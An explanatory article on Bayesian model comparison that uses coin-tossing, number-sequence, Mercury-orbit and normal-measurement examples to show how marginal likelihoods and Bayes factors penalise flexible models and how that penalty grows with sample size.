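# Bayesian Occam's razor: how marginal likelihoods penalise flexible models, and why weak effects can look worse in small samples

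## What is a marginal likelihood, and what does it compare?

Bayesian model comparison uses data to compare rival statistical models. It scores each model by its marginal likelihood, the probability the model assigned to the observed data before being fitted to them. The ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods is the factor by which the data should change a person's relative belief in the two models. Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist and statistician, developed the method in a 1935 paper and in his book *Theory of Probability*. According to *Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995), the standard review of the subject, the statistician I. J. Good credited Alan Turing with finding the method independently at about the same time.

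Bayesian model comparison penalises flexible models, those that could have accommodated many different results, even if nobody builds in a preference for simple theories. This property is called the "Bayesian Occam's razor", after the old advice to accept the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Because of the penalty, a modest amount of data can count against a weak effect that is real, and the evidence comes to favour the effect only as more data arrive.

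### Two models of one coin

Suppose someone tosses a coin n times to find out whether it is fair, and records the results in order. Let θ (theta) be the chance of heads on any one toss, and assume that no toss influences another. Theta is a parameter, a number in the model that we don't observe directly.

Under the null model, θ, the chance of heads, is exactly one half. Under the flexible model, θ could be anything from 0 to 1, and every value carries equal weight. The probability that θ lies between 0.2 and 0.3 is therefore one tenth, the same as for 0.5 to 0.6. This spread of weight, fixed before the first toss, is called the prior on θ.

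The prior is part of the model. David MacKay's textbook chapter *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor* (2003) defines a model as a prior together with the predictions that follow from each value of the parameter. So two people who agree that the coin might have any bias have different models if they weight the biases differently. In *Marginal likelihoods in phylogenetics* (2018), a review for biologists who reconstruct evolutionary trees, four priors applied to the same coin-tossing data gave four different marginal likelihoods.

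Setting θ to one half turns the flexible model into the null model, so statisticians call the two models nested. Nested models are common because researchers often want to know whether an effect exists at all. Kass and Raftery give an example from basketball. Kass collected Larry Bird's shooting record over 44 games of the 1986–87 season, in which Bird's success rate ranged from 21% to 92%. The null model treated every shot as a toss of the same "Larry Bird coin", while the flexible model let the coin change from game to game. An ordinary significance test did not reject the null model, but this left open whether the null model was true or the sample was too small. Comparing the models was a way to find out. Models don't have to be nested to be compared this way. Kass and Raftery's review also discusses models of a gradual and an abrupt fall in ozone pollution in Houston, neither of which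 contains the other.

### Averaging over the prior

The likelihood is the probability of the observed data at one fixed value of the parameter. If the n tosses came up heads k times, in some particular order, the likelihood is

θ^k × (1 − θ)^(n − k),

that is, one factor of θ for each head and one factor of 1 − θ for each tail. With θ fixed at one half, this is 1/2^n whatever the order and whatever the number of heads. The null model has no other value of θ to consider, so 1/2^n is also its marginal likelihood.

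The flexible model is harder to score, because it contains a different likelihood for every value of θ. The Bayesian solution is to average them, using the prior as the weights:

marginal likelihood = ∫ (likelihood at θ) × (prior weight at θ) dθ.

The integral sign means that the sum runs over a continuous range of values. Suppose you pick a coin at random according to the prior, toss it n times, check whether the results match the observed sequence exactly, and put the coin back. If you repeat this a very large number of times, the proportion of matches is the marginal likelihood.

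Two coin tosses show how the averaging works. If both come up heads, the likelihood is θ², which averages 1/3 over all θ from 0 to 1. If the result is heads and then tails, the likelihood is θ(1 − θ), which averages 1/6. Each of these sequences has probability 1/4 under the null model, so two heads are slight evidence for the flexible model, and a head and a tail are slight evidence for the fair coin.

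The general formula needs no calculus. Draw n + 1 random numbers between 0 and 1. Let the number drawn first be the coin's chance of heads, and treat each of the others as a toss, which lands heads if the number falls below the first. This reproduces the flexible model exactly, and the count of heads is simply how many of the other numbers lie below the first one. But the first number is no more likely to be the smallest of the lot than the largest, or to hold any other rank. So every count of heads, from 0 to n, has the same probability, 1/(n + 1). Write C(n, k) for the number of different orders in which k heads can occur among n tosses. These orders are all equally probable, so the marginal likelihood of any one of them is

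1 / ((n + 1) × C(n, k)).

A marginal likelihood on its own tells a researcher almost nothing. For a hundred tosses both models give numbers with about thirty zeros after the decimal point, which reflects only how many sequences of a hundred tosses there are. Simon Farrell and Stephan Lewandowsky make the point in their textbook chapter *Bayesian Model Comparison Using Bayes Factors*: whether a value such as 0.17 is large or small depends on the kind of data and how many there are. What carries information is the ratio of two marginal likelihoods for the same data, and this ratio is the Bayes factor. With the null model on top, statisticians write it BF01; with the flexible model on top, BF10, which is one divided by the other. For the coin,

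BF01 = (n + 1) × C(n, k) / 2^n.

A value above 1 favours the fair coin and a value below 1 favours the flexible model. After a single toss the formula gives exactly 1 whichever way the coin lands, because both models make heads and tails equally likely on the first toss.

Suppose that 55 of 100 tosses come up heads. The probability of this count is about 4.85% under the null model and 1/101, or 0.99%, under the flexible model, which gives every count the same probability. BF01 is therefore about 4.9, meaning that the data were almost five times as probable under the fair coin as under the flexible model. Using the probability of the particular sequence of tosses would give the same ratio, because the number of possible orders cancels.

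### Odds before and after the data

It is tempting to read this as "the coin is five times more likely to be fair than biased". That does not follow, because the Bayes factor is a ratio between probabilities of the data. To get to probabilities of the models, one has to say how plausible each of them was to begin with. The odds between two models before the data are the prior odds, the odds afterwards are the posterior odds, and Bayes' theorem connects them:

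posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor.

"Prior" has two meanings here, which often confuses people. The prior on the parameter spreads weight over values of θ within one model, while the prior odds divide belief between the two models. Computing the Bayes factor requires the prior on the parameter but not the prior odds. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026), a comparison of ways to measure evidence, makes the same distinction.

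Three people can agree on how strongly the 55 heads favour the fair coin and still reach different conclusions, because they started with different probabilities. The first thought the two models equally plausible and should now give the fair coin a probability of 0.83. The second took the coin out of ordinary change and put the odds on fairness at 99 to 1, which should now rise to about 485 to 1. The third had reason to suspect a trick and gave the flexible model a probability of 0.8, which should now fall to about 0.45.

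Researchers fairly often mistake the Bayes factor for the posterior odds. Tendeiro et al. (2024), in *Diagnosing the misuse of the Bayes factor in applied research*, examined 167 articles, mostly from psychology, and found that 13.2% defined the Bayes factor as if it were the posterior odds and 20.4% interpreted their results that way. The two are equal only when the prior odds are even. *The Single Most Prevalent Misinterpretation of Bayes' Rule*, a Bayesian Spectacles blog post by the psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues, gives an example where they differ greatly. A breathalyser always detects a drunk driver but also gives a positive result for 5% of sober ones, so a positive test gives a Bayes factor of 20 in favour of drunkenness. If only one driver in a thousand is drunk, a randomly stopped driver who tests positive is still about 98% likely to be sober.

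A Bayes factor compares only the two models used to compute it. The factor of 4.9 in favour of the fair coin is relative to one particular rival, in which a coin that nearly always lands heads is as plausible as one that is slightly off balance. Someone who thinks real coins are at most slightly off balance would need to compute a different Bayes factor, with a rival model that reflects that belief. Both models in a comparison could also be poor, for example if each toss partly depended on the one before.

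Comparing models is a separate task from estimating a parameter, and MacKay puts the two at different levels of inference. Estimating θ means assuming one model is true and finding which values are plausible within it. Campbell and Gustafson (2022), in *Bayes factors and posterior estimation*, do both with the same two coin models and 60 heads in 100 tosses, and the results seem to conflict. Under the flexible model, θ has a 95% probability of lying between 0.502 and 0.691, which excludes one half, yet the Bayes factor is about 1.1 to 1 in favour of the fair coin. Campbell and Gustafson argue that the results don't contradict each other because they rest on different prior odds. Reporting that interval assumes the flexible model, which gives the fair coin a prior probability of zero, whereas reading the Bayes factor as the odds that the coin is fair assumes even prior odds. Starting from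 even odds in both tasks and averaging over the two models gives an interval of 0.500 to 0.676, which includes one half.

Researchers often report the natural logarithm of BF10, which Good called the "weight of evidence", instead of the Bayes factor. A value of zero favours neither model, positive values favour the flexible model, and negative values favour the null. Values equally far from zero in opposite directions are equally strong evidence, which is hard to see on the ordinary scale, where such a pair would be 5 and 0.2. Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition, so independent pieces of evidence add up. For the 55 heads, the log Bayes factor is about −1.6.

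### The best coin and the average coin

One could also score the flexible model by its likelihood at the best-fitting value of θ, instead of averaging over all values. For 55 heads in 100 tosses, the best value is 0.55, which makes the observed sequence about 1.65 times as probable as a fair coin does, so the flexible model scores slightly better.

If models are chosen by their best fit, no set of tosses could ever count in favour of a fair coin. The flexible model includes the fair coin as a special case, so its best fit is never worse than the null model's. MacKay objects more generally that more complex models can always fit the data better, so picking the best fit every time leads to models that have too many parameters and predict new data badly.

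The marginal likelihood takes in the whole range of θ instead. Here is how probable the 55 heads are at various chances of heads, compared with a fair coin:

| Chance of heads (θ) | Likelihood relative to a fair coin |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.000002 |
| 0.40 | 0.017 |
| 0.45 | 0.22 |
| 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 1.65 |
| 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 0.65 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | 0.011 |
| 0.80 | 0.0000002 |

The maximum of this curve is 1.65. Its average over all values from 0 to 1 is 0.204, which is 1 divided by the Bayes factor of 4.9.

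The same hundred tosses favour the best-fitting biased coin over the fair coin by 1.65 to 1 if we maximise the likelihood, but favour the fair coin over the flexible model by 4.9 to 1 if we average the likelihood over the biases that model allows. The flexible model loses even though it includes a coin with a 55% chance of heads, which fits the data better than the fair coin does, and even though the calculation includes no explicit preference for fair coins.

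## Why does a flexible model lose when a simple one fits nearly as well?

A hundred tosses can produce 101 different counts of heads. The flexible model gives a low probability to the observed count of 55 because it gives so much probability to the other hundred counts.

### One unit of probability

Before any tosses, each model assigns a probability to every possible count of heads, from 0 to 100. Exactly one count will occur, so the 101 probabilities add up to 1. This holds for the flexible model too, because the probabilities add up to 1 for any fixed chance of heads, and averaging over different chances leaves the total unchanged. A model can therefore make one count more probable only by making others less probable.

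The flexible coin model gives each count a probability of 1/101, so only about 21% of its probability is on the 21 counts from 40 to 60. The fair coin model puts about 96% of its probability on those counts, and each of them is more probable under it than under the flexible model. Each of the other 80 counts is more probable under the flexible model, but a nearly fair coin usually gives a count from 40 to 60, where the flexible model does worse.

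MacKay drew this argument as a figure in his 1991 thesis, and it appears again in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*. The horizontal axis represents all possible data sets, and the height of a model's curve is the marginal likelihood it gives to each one. A simple model has a tall, narrow curve. A flexible model's curve is wider and therefore lower, because the area under each curve must be 1. In a middle region, which MacKay labels C1, the narrow curve is higher. Data from that region favour the simple model even though the flexible model allows for them too, while data from further out favour the flexible model.

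The figure is only a sketch, but *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (Mattei, 2019) plots a case with exact curves. The data are a single measurement with a standard deviation of 1. The null model sets the true effect to zero. The flexible model gives the effect a normal prior (a bell curve) centred on zero, with standard deviation s. Averaging over that prior gives another bell curve for the measurement, with variance 1 + s² instead of the null model's 1. If s is 3, the null model's curve is about three times as high at zero, and the two curves cross at about 1.6 on either side. A measurement of 1.5 is about three times as probable if the true effect is exactly 1.5 as it is if the effect is zero, yet the Bayes factor still slightly favours the null model, by 1.15 to 1.

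A model can also be too narrow. *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors* (2021) illustrates this with a figure of three models. The narrowest puts nearly all its probability on datasets unlike the observed one, and the widest spreads its probability so thinly that no possible dataset gets much, so the model in between has the highest marginal likelihood.

### Four numbers and two rules

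MacKay also gives an example in which both models fit the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11 perfectly. One model adds 4 each time and predicts 15 and 19 as the next two numbers. The other calculates each number from the previous number x as −x³/11 + 9x²/11 + 23/11, and predicts −19.9 and 1043.8.

Each explanation belongs to a model. In the first model, each number is the one before it plus n, where n is some whole number. In the second, each number is cx³ + dx² + e, where x is the number before it and c, d and e are fractions.

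For "add n", MacKay lets the first number and n each be any whole number from −50 to 50 with equal probability. That makes 101 × 101 = 10,201 combinations, and only one produces the sequence. The marginal likelihood is therefore 1/10,201, or about 0.0001.

The cubic model has the same prior for the first number. For each fraction, the numerator can be any whole number from −50 to 50 and the denominator any from 1 to 50, which makes 5,050 combinations. Some of these are equal, such as −1/11, −2/22, −3/33 and −4/44.

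| Unknown | Value needed | Combinations allowed | Combinations that give the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | −1 | 101 | 1 |
| c | −1/11 | 5,050 | 4 |
| d | 9/11 | 5,050 | 4 |
| e | 23/11 | 5,050 | 2 |

Multiplying the four chances gives a marginal likelihood of about 2.5 × 10⁻¹². The Bayes factor in favour of "add n" is about forty million, and the posterior odds are the same because MacKay starts from even prior odds. The calculation makes no use of the prior belief, which many people would hold, that "add n" sequences are more common.

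With the right parameter values, each rule produces the sequence with certainty, so both fit equally well. The whole factor of forty million comes from the probability that the cubic model spreads over other sequences.

The odds of forty million to one depend on the ranges chosen, as MacKay admits. If we halve both limits for the fractions, so that numerators run from −25 to 25 and denominators from 1 to 25, the odds fall to about five million to one, still heavily against the cubic model. To favour the cubic model despite these odds, someone would have to have thought it millions of times more plausible than "add n" before seeing any numbers.

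### Mercury's orbit

Mercury's closest point to the sun moves a little on each orbit. By the late nineteenth century astronomers could account for all but about 43 arc-seconds per century of this movement (an arc-second is 1/3600 of a degree). To explain the rest, they proposed an undiscovered planet, a ring of matter around the sun, a slightly flattened sun, and a small change to the exponent in Newton's law of gravitation. Each proposal had a quantity that they could adjust to match the observations. Einstein's general theory of relativity, announced in 1915, had no such quantity and implied a value close to the observed one.

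*Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis* (Jefferys and Berger, 1992) calculated how strongly the observation favoured relativity, using data from a 1921 paper by Charles Lane Poor, an astronomer who opposed the theory. (William Jefferys, also an astronomer, is not Harold Jeffreys.) Poor put the unexplained movement at 41.6 arc-seconds per century, with an uncertainty equivalent to a standard deviation of 2.0, and gave Einstein's prediction as 42.9.

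Under relativity, the measurement should follow a bell curve centred on 42.9 with a standard deviation of 2.0. The height of this curve at the observed value, 41.6, is 0.16. It would have been 0.20 if the observation had matched the prediction exactly.

The rival model is Newton's theory with an adjustable term. Jefferys and Berger had to decide what it would have predicted before anyone measured Mercury. They reasoned that small departures from Newton's theory were more believable than large ones, and that the movement was equally likely to be in either direction. An effect as large as 100 arc-seconds would also have shown up in the orbits of Venus, Earth and Mars. So they gave the unexplained movement a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 50. The resulting predictive density is only 0.0056 at the measured value of 41.6, and the Bayes factor in favour of relativity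 is 28.6.

With its adjustable term set to the best value, the rival model fits the observation about 1.24 times better than relativity does. It loses because the term could have had many other values, which spreads the model's predictions over a wide range of measurements. Relativity assigns the higher probability density only to measurements between about 37.6 and 48.3 arc-seconds. It gives that range a probability of more than 99%, while the rival gives it about 6%. Had the measurement been 20 or 60, the rival model would have won easily.

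The standard deviation of 50 is the obvious weak point, because Jefferys and Berger chose it seventy years after the event. They therefore tried every other value and found that the Bayes factor never falls below 27.76. They then allowed any prior, normal or not, that is symmetric around zero and never rises as the effect gets larger. Even with the prior of this kind that most favours the adjustable theory, the Bayes factor still favours relativity by at least 15 to 1. The adjustable theory could do better only with a prior centred somewhere near 42, which nobody had a reason to choose before measuring the orbit.

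### Counting parameters

In these examples, the model with more adjustable parameters spreads its probability more widely, but the number of parameters can be a misleading guide to that spread. Murray and Ghahramani (2005) found this in *A note on the evidence and Bayesian Occam's razor* when they tested MacKay's figure by calculating a real version of it.

They used a three-by-three grid of points, each of which carries one of two labels, say a cross or a circle. There are 2⁹ = 512 ways to label the grid, few enough to find the marginal likelihood of every one under every model. They compared four models:

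- The model with no parameters makes each label a cross or a circle with equal probability, so each labelling has probability 1/512.
- The model with one parameter lets the chance of a cross rise or fall from left to right across the grid.
- The model with two parameters lets it change in any direction, but the boundary between crosses and circles must pass through the centre of the grid.
- The model with three parameters also lets the boundary move away from the centre.

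Murray and Ghahramani gave each parameter a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation 10. They drew 100 million random sets of parameter values from these priors and averaged the likelihood of each labelling across the sets.

Suppose the left and middle columns contain crosses and the right column contains circles. With well-chosen parameter values, the three-parameter model gives this labelling a probability close to 1. The one-parameter model can give it at most 1/8, because it always treats the three points in the middle column as fair coin tosses. Yet the one-parameter model has the higher marginal likelihood, about 0.05, because it puts about four fifths of its probability on just sixteen labellings, including this one. The three-parameter model spreads its probability over more labellings, because its boundary can have any angle and position.

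So far this agrees with MacKay's figure, but the model with no parameters spread its probability most widely of the four. It had the highest marginal likelihood over a large range of labellings, mostly irregular ones that no straight boundary fits well, and did poorly on the regular ones. Murray and Ghahramani point out that other models without parameters behave differently. A model that gives probability 1/8 to each of eight chosen labellings and zero to the rest would beat all four models on those eight. Averaging the three-parameter model over its prior gives a list of 512 probabilities, which is itself a model with no parameters and has the same marginal likelihoods as the three-parameter model. They conclude that "parameter counting has no real meaning".

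The parameter-free model is a fair coin tossed nine times, and a fair coin was also the simple model in the coin example. Which model looks "spread out" depends on how we list the data. If we list the possible counts of heads, the fair coin concentrates on the middle ones. If we list every sequence of heads and tails, the fair coin gives them all the same probability, and the flexible model concentrates on lopsided ones such as all heads. The Bayes factor is the same either way.

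Murray and Ghahramani's second finding is that their vague prior on the parameters makes strong predictions about the labels. The prior has a standard deviation of 10, which makes large parameter values likely, and a large value here means a sharp boundary, with almost all crosses on one side and almost all circles on the other. If they had used a much narrower prior, the parameters would all have been near zero, every label would have been close to a coin toss, and all the models would have resembled the one without parameters. In this case, narrowing the prior spreads the predictions more evenly across the possible labellings.

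The grid's labellings also have no natural order from simple to complex, although the axis of MacKay's figure seems to imply one. The two labellings that the three-parameter model makes most probable are among the least probable under the models with one and two parameters. When Murray and Ghahramani added the parameters in a different order, the plot looked more like MacKay's, but still no single ordering of the labellings suited every model, and Bayesian comparison doesn't need one.

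An extra parameter sometimes carries no penalty. Fowlie (2026), in *It's all in your head*, compares two laws for a falling object. In one, the distance fallen is a quadratic function of time; the other adds a cubic term. Fowlie gives the cubic coefficient a normal prior with a standard deviation of 50 metres per second cubed and calculates the Bayes factor one measurement at a time. The first measurement favours the quadratic law by a factor of 1.2, the second by 2.9, the third by 18 and the fourth by about 2, for a combined factor of about 120. The third has the largest effect because the first two measurements roughly fix the two unknowns in the quadratic law, which then makes a sharp prediction, while the cubic law still has one unknown undetermined.

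But if the prior's standard deviation is far below 1, the Bayes factor is close to 1. Although the cubic law has one more parameter, it then predicts nearly the same distances as the quadratic one, so the data can't separate them. The sensible prior depends on what the cubic term represents. Fowlie suggests a very narrow prior if the term represents a possible drift in the strength of gravity, and a wide one if the falling object is a fluttering sheet of paper.

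Adding a thousand parameters that have no effect on anything we can observe leaves the marginal likelihood unchanged, as the cosmologist John Peacock points out in a comment on the blog post *Bayes' Razor*. His example is the standard theory of cosmology plus a pink elephant on the far side of every planet in the Milky Way. He concludes that marginal likelihoods don't contain Occam's razor at all, and would use the prior odds to penalise the number of parameters.

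### Where the idea came from

Peacock's remedy is close to the original one by Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys, who wrote three papers on scientific reasoning between 1919 and 1923. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (Etz and Wagenmakers, 2015) traces their work to a puzzle that the philosopher C. D. Broad published in 1918. Suppose we know nothing about how many of 10,000 apple trees bear apples, so we treat every number from 0 to 10,000 as equally probable. If we look at 100 trees and all of them bear apples, the probability that all 10,000 do is still only 101/10,001, or about 1%. On this reasoning, no general law could become probable until we had checked nearly every case.

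Wrinch and Jeffreys solved this by giving the law "all of them do" its own prior probability, whatever the size of the population. The result "100 out of 100" has probability 1 under the law but only 1/101 under the alternative, where every number of trees is equally probable. The flexible coin model gives 100 heads the same probability of 1/101. The Bayes factor for the law is therefore 101, and if the law and the alternative began with equal odds, the law's probability is now 99%. Their 1921 paper also contained the equation that connects prior odds and posterior odds.

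The same paper proposed that simpler laws should have higher prior probabilities, and that the number of adjustable parameters could measure simplicity. Jeffreys later called this the "simplicity postulate". He conceded in *Theory of Probability* that he did not know whether anyone would ever state it precisely enough to give exact probabilities to all laws. The postulate affects the prior odds, so it is separate from the effect in MacKay's figure, which comes from the marginal likelihoods. Mattei therefore counts two Occam's razors in Bayesian model comparison.

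In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane compared a model that predicts one exact value with a flexible model that allows a range of values. In the primrose *Primula sinensis*, two genes on different chromosomes produce new combinations in exactly half of the offspring. For two genes on the same chromosome, the proportion can be anything from zero to one half. The plant has twelve pairs of chromosomes, so Haldane put the odds that the genes are on different chromosomes at 11 to 1. He then supposed that 160 of 400 seedlings showed new combinations. This is far from the 200 that the exact model predicts, so the Bayes factor favours the flexible model by nearly 400 to 1. The probability that the genes are on different chromosomes falls from 92% to 2.8%.

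Jeffreys knew of Haldane's work, and Etz and Wagenmakers suggest that it may have prompted him to turn his own ideas into practical tests, which he published from 1935 onwards. In a 1983 interview he described his main contribution as putting half of the probability on a constant being zero and spreading the other half over a range of values. These tests already penalised the wider model, but Jefferys and Berger note that Jeffreys never explicitly called this a form of Occam's razor. The physicist E. T. Jaynes seems to have been the first to make the connection explicit, in 1979. The statisticians Adrian Smith and David Spiegelhalter made it independently a year later and called the Bayes factor a "fully automatic Occam's Razor". Jaynes also warned that it is easy to invent cases in which Bayes' theorem contradicts Occam, because the result depends on the prior on the extra parameter.

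## How large is the penalty, and how does it grow with the data?

For 55 heads in 100 tosses, the best-fitting coin makes the data 1.65 times as probable as a fair coin does. Averaged over its prior, the flexible model makes them only 0.204 times as probable as a fair coin does, which is about an eighth of the probability under the best-fitting coin. In *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, MacKay calls this fraction the Occam factor. It depends on how precisely the data determine the parameter, so it changes as data accumulate.

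### Posterior width over prior width

Only coins with θ fairly close to 0.55 add much to the average, so the average is roughly the likelihood's peak height times the share of the prior that lies under the peak.

Laplace's method, a standard way to approximate integrals, makes this precise. Near its maximum, the logarithm of the likelihood is close to a downward-curving parabola, so the likelihood itself is close to a bell curve. The area under a bell curve is its height times its standard deviation times √(2π), which is about 2.5. If the prior is flat over some range, dividing this area by the length of the range gives

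marginal likelihood ≈ best-fit likelihood × (posterior width / prior width).

The prior width is the length of the range. The bell curve also describes how plausible each parameter value is after the data (the posterior distribution), and the posterior width is about 2.5 of its standard deviations. The Occam factor is the posterior width divided by the prior width.

For the coin, the standard deviation is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 100), or about 0.050, which makes the posterior width 0.125. The prior width is 1. Multiplying 1.65 by 0.125 gives 0.206, and the exact answer is 0.204.

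MacKay suggests treating the flexible model as a collection of submodels, only one of which remains plausible after seeing the data. A hundred tosses can distinguish roughly eight ranges of θ, and the Occam factor is one over that number. The base-2 logarithm of the number of ranges, here about three bits, measures how much we have learned about θ. If the data have no bearing on a parameter, its posterior is as wide as its prior and the factor is 1. Peacock illustrates this by adding a thousand pink elephants to cosmology, which leaves its marginal likelihood unchanged.

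The prior width matters just as much. If the prior restricted θ to between 0.3 and 0.7, its width would be 0.4, and the Bayes factor in favour of the fair coin would drop from 4.9 to about 2.

As the number of tosses, n, grows, the posterior gets narrower. The log likelihood is a sum with one term per toss, so its curvature at the peak grows in proportion to n, and the width of the bell curve shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Quadrupling the number of tosses halves the Occam factor. For 55% heads, the factor is about 0.125 after 100 tosses, 0.0125 after 10,000 and 0.00125 after a million. A parameter therefore lowers the log marginal likelihood by half of ln n, plus a constant. Each tenfold increase in the data lowers it by another 1.15, which divides the marginal likelihood by about 3.2.

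### BIC and what it leaves out

With d parameters, the same argument applies in d directions at once. Laplace's approximation to the log marginal likelihood then has four parts:

- the log likelihood at the best fit, which grows in proportion to n;
- minus (d/2) ln n;
- the logarithm of the prior density at the best fit;
- a term that depends on d and on how sharply a single observation constrains the parameters.

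The last two settle down to constants as data accumulate. In 1978 the statistician Gideon Schwarz proposed dropping them, which leaves

best-fit log likelihood − (d/2) ln n.

This is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC. Many programs report it multiplied by −2, so that lower values are better. It is popular because it can be calculated from the best fit and a count of the parameters, without choosing a prior or working out an integral.

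BIC's error does not disappear with more data, though. For the coin, BIC gives the flexible model a score of 1.65/√100 = 0.165 relative to the fair coin, so it favours the fair coin by about 6.1 to 1 instead of the exact 4.9 to 1. If the share of heads stayed at 55%, BIC would still be off by a factor of about 1.25 after a million tosses, but the Bayes factor would be so large that the error wouldn't matter. In a small sample, or in a model with many parameters, the constants BIC leaves out can determine which model is favoured.

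### Fit minus flexibility

Splitting the marginal likelihood into a fit and a penalty doesn't actually require an approximation, as Rougier and Priebe (2019), in *The exact form of the 'Ockham factor' in model selection*, point out. Bayes' theorem inside a single model gives

posterior density = likelihood × prior density / marginal likelihood

for every value of the parameter. We can rearrange this to put the marginal likelihood on the left, take logarithms, and evaluate everything at the fitted value of the parameter:

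log marginal likelihood = log likelihood at the fitted value − ln(posterior density / prior density).

Rougier and Priebe call the last term "flexibility". It is large when the data concentrate the model's probability into a small region of a wide prior. Their fitted value is the peak of the posterior, which is the same as the best fit when the prior is flat. For the coin, the posterior density at 0.55 is 8.08 and the prior density is 1, so the flexibility is ln 8.08 = 2.09. The log likelihood at 0.55 relative to a fair coin is 0.50, so the log Bayes factor is 0.50 − 2.09 = −1.59.

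They point out that, because the split is exact, selecting models by fit minus some other penalty is the same as starting from the marginal likelihood and adjusting it by the difference between the two penalties. They ask what fault in the marginal likelihood this adjustment is meant to correct, and accept that a good answer may exist in some applications.

For a linear model with normal noise, Rougier and Priebe show that flexibility minus (d/2) ln n tends to a constant that depends on the width of the prior, the noise and the size of the parameters. They warn against ignoring this constant. Because ln n is only about 2.3 times the number of digits in n, the sample may have to be huge before (d/2) ln n dominates. They recommend estimating the marginal likelihood directly. Their identity alone doesn't make that easier, because calculating the posterior density normally requires either the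 marginal likelihood or a simulation.

### An exact formula for normal measurements

The rest of this discussion uses a simple case in which we can calculate the penalty exactly. Suppose we take n independent measurements, each from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 centred on the true effect δ (delta). The null model sets δ to 0. The flexible model gives δ a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation τ (tau), the prior scale. A small τ means we expect any effect to be small.

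Only the average of the measurements matters, because the way they scatter around their average is equally probable whatever δ is. Under the null model, the average follows a bell curve centred on 0 with variance 1/n. Under the flexible model there are two sources of variation, the effect and the noise, so the variance is τ² + 1/n. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the heights of these two curves at the observed average. Let z be the observed average times √n, which is its distance from zero in standard errors. The ratio then simplifies to

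BF10 = (1 + nτ²)^(−1/2) × exp[ (z²/2) × nτ²/(1 + nτ²) ].

With a single measurement and τ = 3, this is Mattei's pair of crossing curves from the previous section.

Taking logarithms gives a difference between two terms:

log BF10 = fit term − penalty term,

where the fit term is (z²/2) × nτ²/(1 + nτ²) and the penalty term is ½ ln(1 + nτ²).

As before, the penalty √(1 + nτ²) is the prior width divided by the posterior width, since the data reduce the standard deviation of our belief about δ from τ to τ/√(1 + nτ²). It depends only on the sample size n and the prior scale τ, so we can calculate it before the experiment from the planned sample size.

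The fit term is never negative. In it, z²/2 is the log likelihood ratio between the best-fitting effect and no effect. The factor nτ²/(1 + nτ²) reduces this log ratio slightly, because the prior makes large effects less plausible, and approaches 1 as the sample grows.

For example, suppose τ = 1 and 100 measurements average 0.2, so z is 2. The fit term is 1.98, which multiplies the Bayes factor by 7.2. The penalty term is 2.31, which divides it by 10. BF10 is 0.72, so the data slightly favour the null model, although a conventional significance test would reject it at the 5% level.

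If z stays the same and n grows, the penalty increasingly outweighs the flexible model's better fit. With τ = 1 and z = 1.96, the 5% threshold, ten measurements favour the flexible model by 1.7 to 1, while a hundred favour the null model by 1.5 to 1. In a trial with 5,000, the null model is ahead by 10.4 to 1 (Lovric, 2025, *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*). This happens because an average 1.96 standard errors from zero is 0.62 with ten measurements but only 0.028 with 5,000. A model whose prior is spread over effects of around 1 gives little probability to effects that close to zero.

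The formula also works for any estimate that is roughly normal and has a known standard error, such as a difference between two groups or the logarithm of a hazard ratio. The squared ratio of the prior scale to the standard error then replaces nτ². Pawel and Held (2024) apply this general version in *Closed-Form Power and Sample Size Calculations for Bayes Factors* and trace the formula back to a 1936 paper by Jeffreys.

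Pawel and Held discuss a trial of the antidepressant mirtazapine for agitation in people with dementia. On a scale from 29 to 203, agitation was 1.74 points lower with the drug than with a placebo, with a standard error of 2.77. The investigators had planned the trial around a difference of 6 points. If we take 6 as the prior scale, nτ² becomes (6/2.77)² = 4.7. The penalty term divides BF10 by 2.4, the fit term multiplies it by 1.2, and the result favours "no effect" by about 2 to 1. Pawel and Held instead compare "no effect" with a benefit of exactly 6 points and get 2.7 to 1, which is also weak evidence.

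BIC gives BF10 = n^(−1/2) × exp(z²/2), which is nearly the same as the exact result when τ = 1. Statisticians call the τ = 1 prior a unit information prior because it is as wide as the spread of a single observation. It is much too wide for a researcher who expects small effects. With τ = 0.2 and n = 100, the exact penalty divides the Bayes factor by 2.2, while BIC divides it by 10.

### Slow evidence for the null, fast evidence for an effect

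What happens to the two terms as n grows depends on whether the effect is real. If the null model is true, z behaves like a single draw from a standard bell curve however many measurements we take, so z² averages 1. The fit term therefore averages less than one half, while the penalty keeps growing:

average log BF10 = ½ × nτ²/(1 + nτ²) − ½ ln(1 + nτ²).

If there is a true effect δ, the expected value of z is √n × δ, so z² averages 1 + nδ², and

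average log BF10 = ½ (1 + nδ²) × nτ²/(1 + nτ²) − ½ ln(1 + nτ²).

For large n the fit term is now close to nδ²/2, which grows in proportion to the number of measurements. The penalty is exactly the same as before and grows only logarithmically, so it must lose in the end. Here are the averages for τ = 1:

| Measurements | Average log BF10 if δ = 0 | Average log BF10 if δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.7 | 0.4 |
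| 100 | −1.8 | 10.6 |
| 1,000 | −3.0 | 122 |
| 10,000 | −4.1 | 1,246 |

For the log Bayes factor to average log 100 in favour of the true model, we need about 50 measurements if the effect is 0.5, but about 27,000 if there is no effect. The sample size also limits how strongly the data can support the null model. BF01 is largest when the measurements average exactly zero, where it equals √(1 + nτ²), so 100 measurements with τ = 1 can favour the null by at most about 10 to 1.

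Misleading results are nevertheless uncommon when the null is true. In the same set-up, about 3% of samples of 100 favour the flexible model, compared with about 0.2% of samples of 10,000. Given enough data, the Bayes factor will almost certainly favour whichever of the two models is true, a property called consistency.

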